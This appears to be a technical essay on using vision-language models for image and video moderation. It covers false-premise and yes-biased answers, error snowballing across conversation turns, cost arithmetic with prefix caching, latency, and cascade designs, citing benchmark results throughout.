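The wording of a question can raise its error rate. For example, "Is the knife in the character's hand bloody?" presupposes a knife, and a model restricted to "Yes" or "No" cannot indicate that there isn't one.

In *FPCO-Dialog*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how often VLMs correct false details in questions when they can answer freely. They asked 20 models ten questions about an object in each of 1,080 photographs. The first three questions described the object correctly, and the other seven repeated one false detail, such as calling a train a bus. On average, the models openly corrected a wrong identity 56% of the time, a wrong attribute such as colour 41% of the time, and a wrong location 15% of the time. They wrongly "corrected" accurate descriptions about 1% of the time.

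A model isn't always wrong to leave a false detail in a question uncorrected. If someone asks whether "the gray road bicycle on the right" has drop handlebars and the only bicycle isn't on the right, "yes" can still be the useful answer. But in moderation, the false detail may be the violation the question is meant to detect. It is safer to ask "Is there a bloody knife in the character's hand?", because "no" is then the correct answer if there is no knife.

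A wrong conditioning statement is also a false premise, and it could cause several mistakes at once because it accompanies every question. If a system introduces a photograph of a real injury as a game screenshot, the model may interpret the blood as harmless in each answer. Ma and colleagues didn't test such statements.

Models can also favour one answer regardless of the image. *VaPR* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL tended to answer "Yes" even when "No" was correct, and that further training on pairs of better and worse answers made them more likely to answer "No". In *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025), the older models LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-chat agreed with absurd statements about pictures 78% and 75% of the time.

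The problem persists, at least with text. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models are strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no", though calibration can often remove the bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that putting questions into yes-or-no form significantly changed the answers across models, tasks and three languages.

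Small biases add up quickly over several questions. If a new model raises the false-positive rate from 2% to 5% per question, six independent questions under an any-yes rule will flag 26.5% of safe images instead of 11.4%. If the new model answers "no" more often and recall falls from 95% to 90% per condition, a rule that requires four conditions to be met will catch 66% of unsafe images instead of 81%.

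### Answers that contradict each other

Separate queries can produce contradictory answers. In a street-scene example from *Be Consistent!* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "No" when asked whether there were more people on the sidewalk than cars on the road, but then chose "greater" when asked whether the number of people was greater or less than the number of cars.

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) measured this on optical illusions by asking opposite questions, such as whether two things were the same and whether they were different. The same small model gave identical answers in 46.8% of pairs. Illusions are unusually difficult, so the rate on ordinary pictures should be lower.

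A moderator could check answers by asking opposite questions. If the model answers "Yes" to both "Is the wound bleeding?" and "Is the wound free of blood?", the system can treat the condition as unclear and send the image to a stronger model. This would expose a model that answers "Yes" to everything, but it doubles the number of queries. It would also miss mistakes when the two answers are consistent but both wrong, as happened with many pairs in the illusion tests.

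### Mistakes carried into the next question

Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested how an earlier mistake in a conversation affects the next answer. They asked 4,973 questions about pictures, either alone or after an exchange in which the model had supposedly described the picture. ChatGPT wrote the descriptions, including false ones that contradicted the correct answer. The table gives accuracy.

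| What came before the question | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen-VL-Chat | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% | 78% | 60% |
| A correct description | 89% | 88% | not given |
| An irrelevant exchange | 65% | 75% | not given |
| A description with a relevant mistake | 15% | 20% | 52% |

The irrelevant exchange lowered the score by only a few points, so the length of the conversation can't explain the much larger drop after the false description. LLaVA-1.5 switched to the false description's answer on 78% of the questions it had answered correctly when they were asked alone. GPT-4V was much more resistant. Telling the open models to answer from the image didn't help.

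A correct description helped a lot, so a shared conversation isn't always worse. With LLaVA-1.5's figures, it would break even with separate queries if about 76% of the descriptions were right about the relevant fact:

$$0.76 \times 89\% + 0.24 \times 15\% \approx 71\%$$

The figure for Qwen-VL-Chat is about 85%. These estimates are rough because a model that describes a picture wrongly might also have answered the separate question wrongly.

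*MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 2,000 conversations of six questions each. The third question contains a false assumption about the image, the fourth and fifth build on it, and the sixth is an instruction to look closely at the image again.

| Model | Question 1 | Question 3 | Question 5 | Question 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 47% | 49% | 78% |
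| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 51% | 11% | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60% | 57% | 9% | 69% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65% | 61% | 65% | 76% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models still have the visual information but give too much weight to the conversation. The recovery on the last question supports this. However, the questions differ from turn to turn, so their difficulty may explain some of the changes. Kimi K2.5 did as well on the fifth question as on the first, which suggests that some newer models can resist a false premise for several turns.

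A follow-up question can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) found that follow-up questions often led VLMs to change details they had described correctly. A moderator who asks "Are you sure there is no weapon?" may therefore cause a false alarm.

### Separate queries or one conversation

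Text models have trouble with long conversations even when nobody has deliberately inserted an error. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave 15 models the same instructions either all at once or in pieces over several turns. Performance on six tasks, including coding and mathematics, was on average 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces. When they put all the pieces into one message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so most of the loss came from spreading the information over turns, not from the new wording.

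The models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early and then relied on it. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss to models misunderstanding what the user wants rather than to a lack of ability.

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with five models. Scores out of 100 fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and up to 22.4 for the others. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the models write the last reply again. On tasks with a right or wrong result, this fixed 50.9% of the failures but made 14.7% of the successes fail. Across all six tasks, the average score rose by only 2.7 points, so the models' own earlier replies seem to explain a fairly small part of the loss.

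Performance should drop less in multi-step questioning than in these tasks, because each sub-question is complete in itself. Laban and Hayashi found no drop in translation, where each turn added more sentences, and they expect less trouble with classification than with writing. Revealing a policy gradually would be risky, for example by asking whether an image breaks a rule and mentioning the exceptions only afterwards.

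Separate queries are the better default for sub-questions about visible facts. Asking the questions in one conversation makes the answers more likely to be wrong together, which is especially harmful when a rule requires several conditions to guard against false alarms. A shared conversation is more useful when a later question depends on an earlier answer, such as where the blood is. Even then, the system can put that answer into a new query, though any mistake in it will carry over.

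### What a million images cost

Providers usually charge separately for input and output tokens. Let $I$ be the number of tokens for the image, $S$ for the instructions that all the questions share, $Q$ for one question and $O$ for one answer. With $n$ separate queries, an image costs

$$C = n\,(I + S + Q)\,p_{\text{in}} + n\,O\,p_{\text{out}}$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token. The image is usually by far the largest part, so most of the money goes on processing the same picture again.

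Prefix caching avoids this. The system stores the processed beginning of the prompt and reuses it when another prompt begins in exactly the same way. If the provider charges a lower price $p_{\text{cache}}$ for stored tokens, the cost becomes

$$C = (I + S)\,p_{\text{in}} + (n - 1)(I + S)\,p_{\text{cache}} + n\,Q\,p_{\text{in}} + n\,O\,p_{\text{out}}$$

The image and shared instructions have to come before the question, because the prompts are identical only up to the question. Putting the question first also lowered accuracy for most of the models in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*.

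The example below assumes 1,000 tokens for the image, 100 for the shared instructions, 20 for each question and one for each short answer. It uses round prices for a cheap model, not any provider's actual prices: $0.20 per million tokens for input, $0.02 for stored input and $1.00 for output. For a million images, the cost in dollars of each type of token is the number of those tokens per image times their price per million.

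| Method | Working | Cost per million images |
|---|---|---|
| Single-prompt probe | 1,120 × 0.20 + 1 × 1.00 | $225 |
| Seven queries, no reuse | 7 × 225 | $1,575 |
| Seven queries, with reuse | 1,100 × 0.20 + 6,600 × 0.02 + 140 × 0.20 + 7 × 1.00 | $387 |
| Seven questions in one prompt, 30-token reply | 1,240 × 0.20 + 30 × 1.00 | $278 |
| One query with 200 tokens of reasoning | 1,120 × 0.20 + 200 × 1.00 | $424 |

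Seven queries cost seven times as much as one without reuse, but only 1.7 times as much with it, which is slightly less than a single chain of thought. The ranking could change with other prices. Reuse saves more when the shared instructions include a long policy, and less when the image is small.

Reuse also reduces the savings from a gate. If 40% of images pass the gate, the seven-query system costs $765 without reuse, a saving of $810, and $290 with reuse, a saving of only $97. The gate limits recall equally in both cases, so with reuse its savings alone may no longer justify it. Stopping an any-yes system at the first "yes" saves little, because most images are safe and need every question. When a rule requires every condition, stopping at the first "no" can save a lot.

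Ordinary prefix caching reuses results that the model would otherwise recompute, so it shouldn't make the answers worse. Some systems save more computation by discarding part of the image, but this can cause errors that carry over to later questions. *Accelerating Multimodal Large Language Models with Prior-Corrected Token Reduction* (2026) gives an example in which one such method reduced the image at the first question. LLaVA-1.5 then swapped the text of two street signs and repeated the error at the next question, because both answers used the same reduced image.

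Another way to reduce computation is to convert the image to text once and reuse the text. *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that stores a VLM's description of each image, which a language model then compares with the user's rules. On 473 deliberately confusing posts, its false-positive rate was 74.3% lower than that of a text-only filter. The text-only filter couldn't see the images, so this comparison doesn't show that separating description from judgment helped. Later checks also can't use any detail that the stored description leaves out.

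Actual costs vary widely. *UNIVID* (2026) describes a video moderation model that costs about $180 per million videos on the company's own processors, compared with more than $3,000 for commercial VLMs. This implies about $3.70 per hour for each Nvidia H100 at the reported 5.7 videos per second. Checking a million posts against the full policy would cost about $10,000 with Gemini and $16,000 with GPT-5.6, based on the costs reported for ModerationBench.

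### Delay

Independent queries can run at the same time, so the delay is roughly that of the slowest query. In a shared conversation, each question can be sent only after the previous one is answered. If each query takes 0.3 seconds, seven in a row take 2.1 seconds, while a gate query followed by six parallel queries takes 0.6 seconds. The gate query also processes the image first, so the others can reuse the cached result.

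Running queries in parallel doesn't reduce computation, and it increases the chance of a slow result. If 1% of queries take more than a second, the chance that at least one of seven does is 1 − 0.99⁷ = 6.8%. CLUE, which also uses an object detector and written reasoning, takes 22 to 102 seconds per image.

### Cascades

A cascade uses a cheap model on every image and an expensive one on only some of them. Often, the cheap model passes images that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and forwards the rest to the expensive model. *CascadeFilter* (2026), a system for filtering text records, chooses the thresholds for all its stages together and compares the combinations by total token cost, because a change at one stage affects how many records reach the next.

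Suppose a small model answers one question about each of a million images for $22.50, a tenth of the single probe's price in the table, and forwards 10% of them. The larger model answers its seven questions about those images, with reuse, for $38.70. The total is about $61, compared with $387 for running the larger model on every image. But if the small model forwards only 95% of the unsafe images and the larger one catches 91% of those, recall falls to 86%.

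Precision should improve, because a larger share of the forwarded images are unsafe. In this example, the share rises from 2.7% to about 26% after the first stage. The larger model's false-positive rate would also be higher on these images, because the safe ones that the small model forwards resemble violations. At a false-positive rate of 12%, roughly Gemini's rate on Bluesky's near-moderated posts, the cascade's precision would be 72%, up from 45%. If the rate stayed at 3.1%, precision would be 91%.

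The expensive model also has to be right where the cheap one is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch found only small gains from cascades in their text experiments because the language-model judges, even with high reasoning effort, repeated nearly all the confident mistakes of a cheaper kind of judge. A cascade that forwards only uncertain cases would never send those mistakes to the expensive model.

Some services may not need the expensive model. In *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), compact models were as accurate as larger ones at judging whether videos were suitable for advertisers, and they cost much less. *GMP* (2026), a moderation benchmark, suggests that mid-sized models can handle most routine content.

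*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascade that TikTok uses for videos. Its first stage, the router, compares each new video with a collection of known high-risk videos instead of asking questions, and forwards the new video if it is similar. A fine-tuned version of LLaVA then scores each forwarded video by the probability it assigns to the answer "yes".

The router removed 97.5% of the traffic, and the cascade used 1.5% of the computation needed to run the VLM on all the traffic. In live tests on 12 kinds of violation, the system acted automatically on 41% more videos, and precision improved by 19%.

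Wang, Shi and colleagues also found that asking the VLM separately about a video's specific violation and the overall verdict gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 68.7%, compared with 66.3% for the overall question alone. Four formulas for combining the two answers changed the 68.7% by at most 0.1 points. The gain is small and may come partly from training with the more detailed labels, but the measure doesn't depend on one threshold.

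The researchers acknowledge that the router can miss violations, but don't say how often. Their 50,000 test videos all came from the router's output, so the offline scores exclude the videos it discarded. The router also can't catch more violations than the number of videos it forwards. If 2.7% of the videos were unsafe, even a perfect router that forwarded 2.5% would miss at least 7% of the violations. This limit wouldn't matter if a much smaller share of videos were unsafe.

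A service can estimate the missing rate by labelling a random sample of the discarded videos. Suppose the router discards 975,000 of a million videos, and people find five violations in a sample of 10,000. The router has then discarded an estimated 490 violations. If the 25,000 forwarded videos contain 4,000 violations, the router's recall is about 89%. This estimate is very rough because the sample contains only five violations, and a reliable figure requires paying people to look at many thousands of harmless videos.
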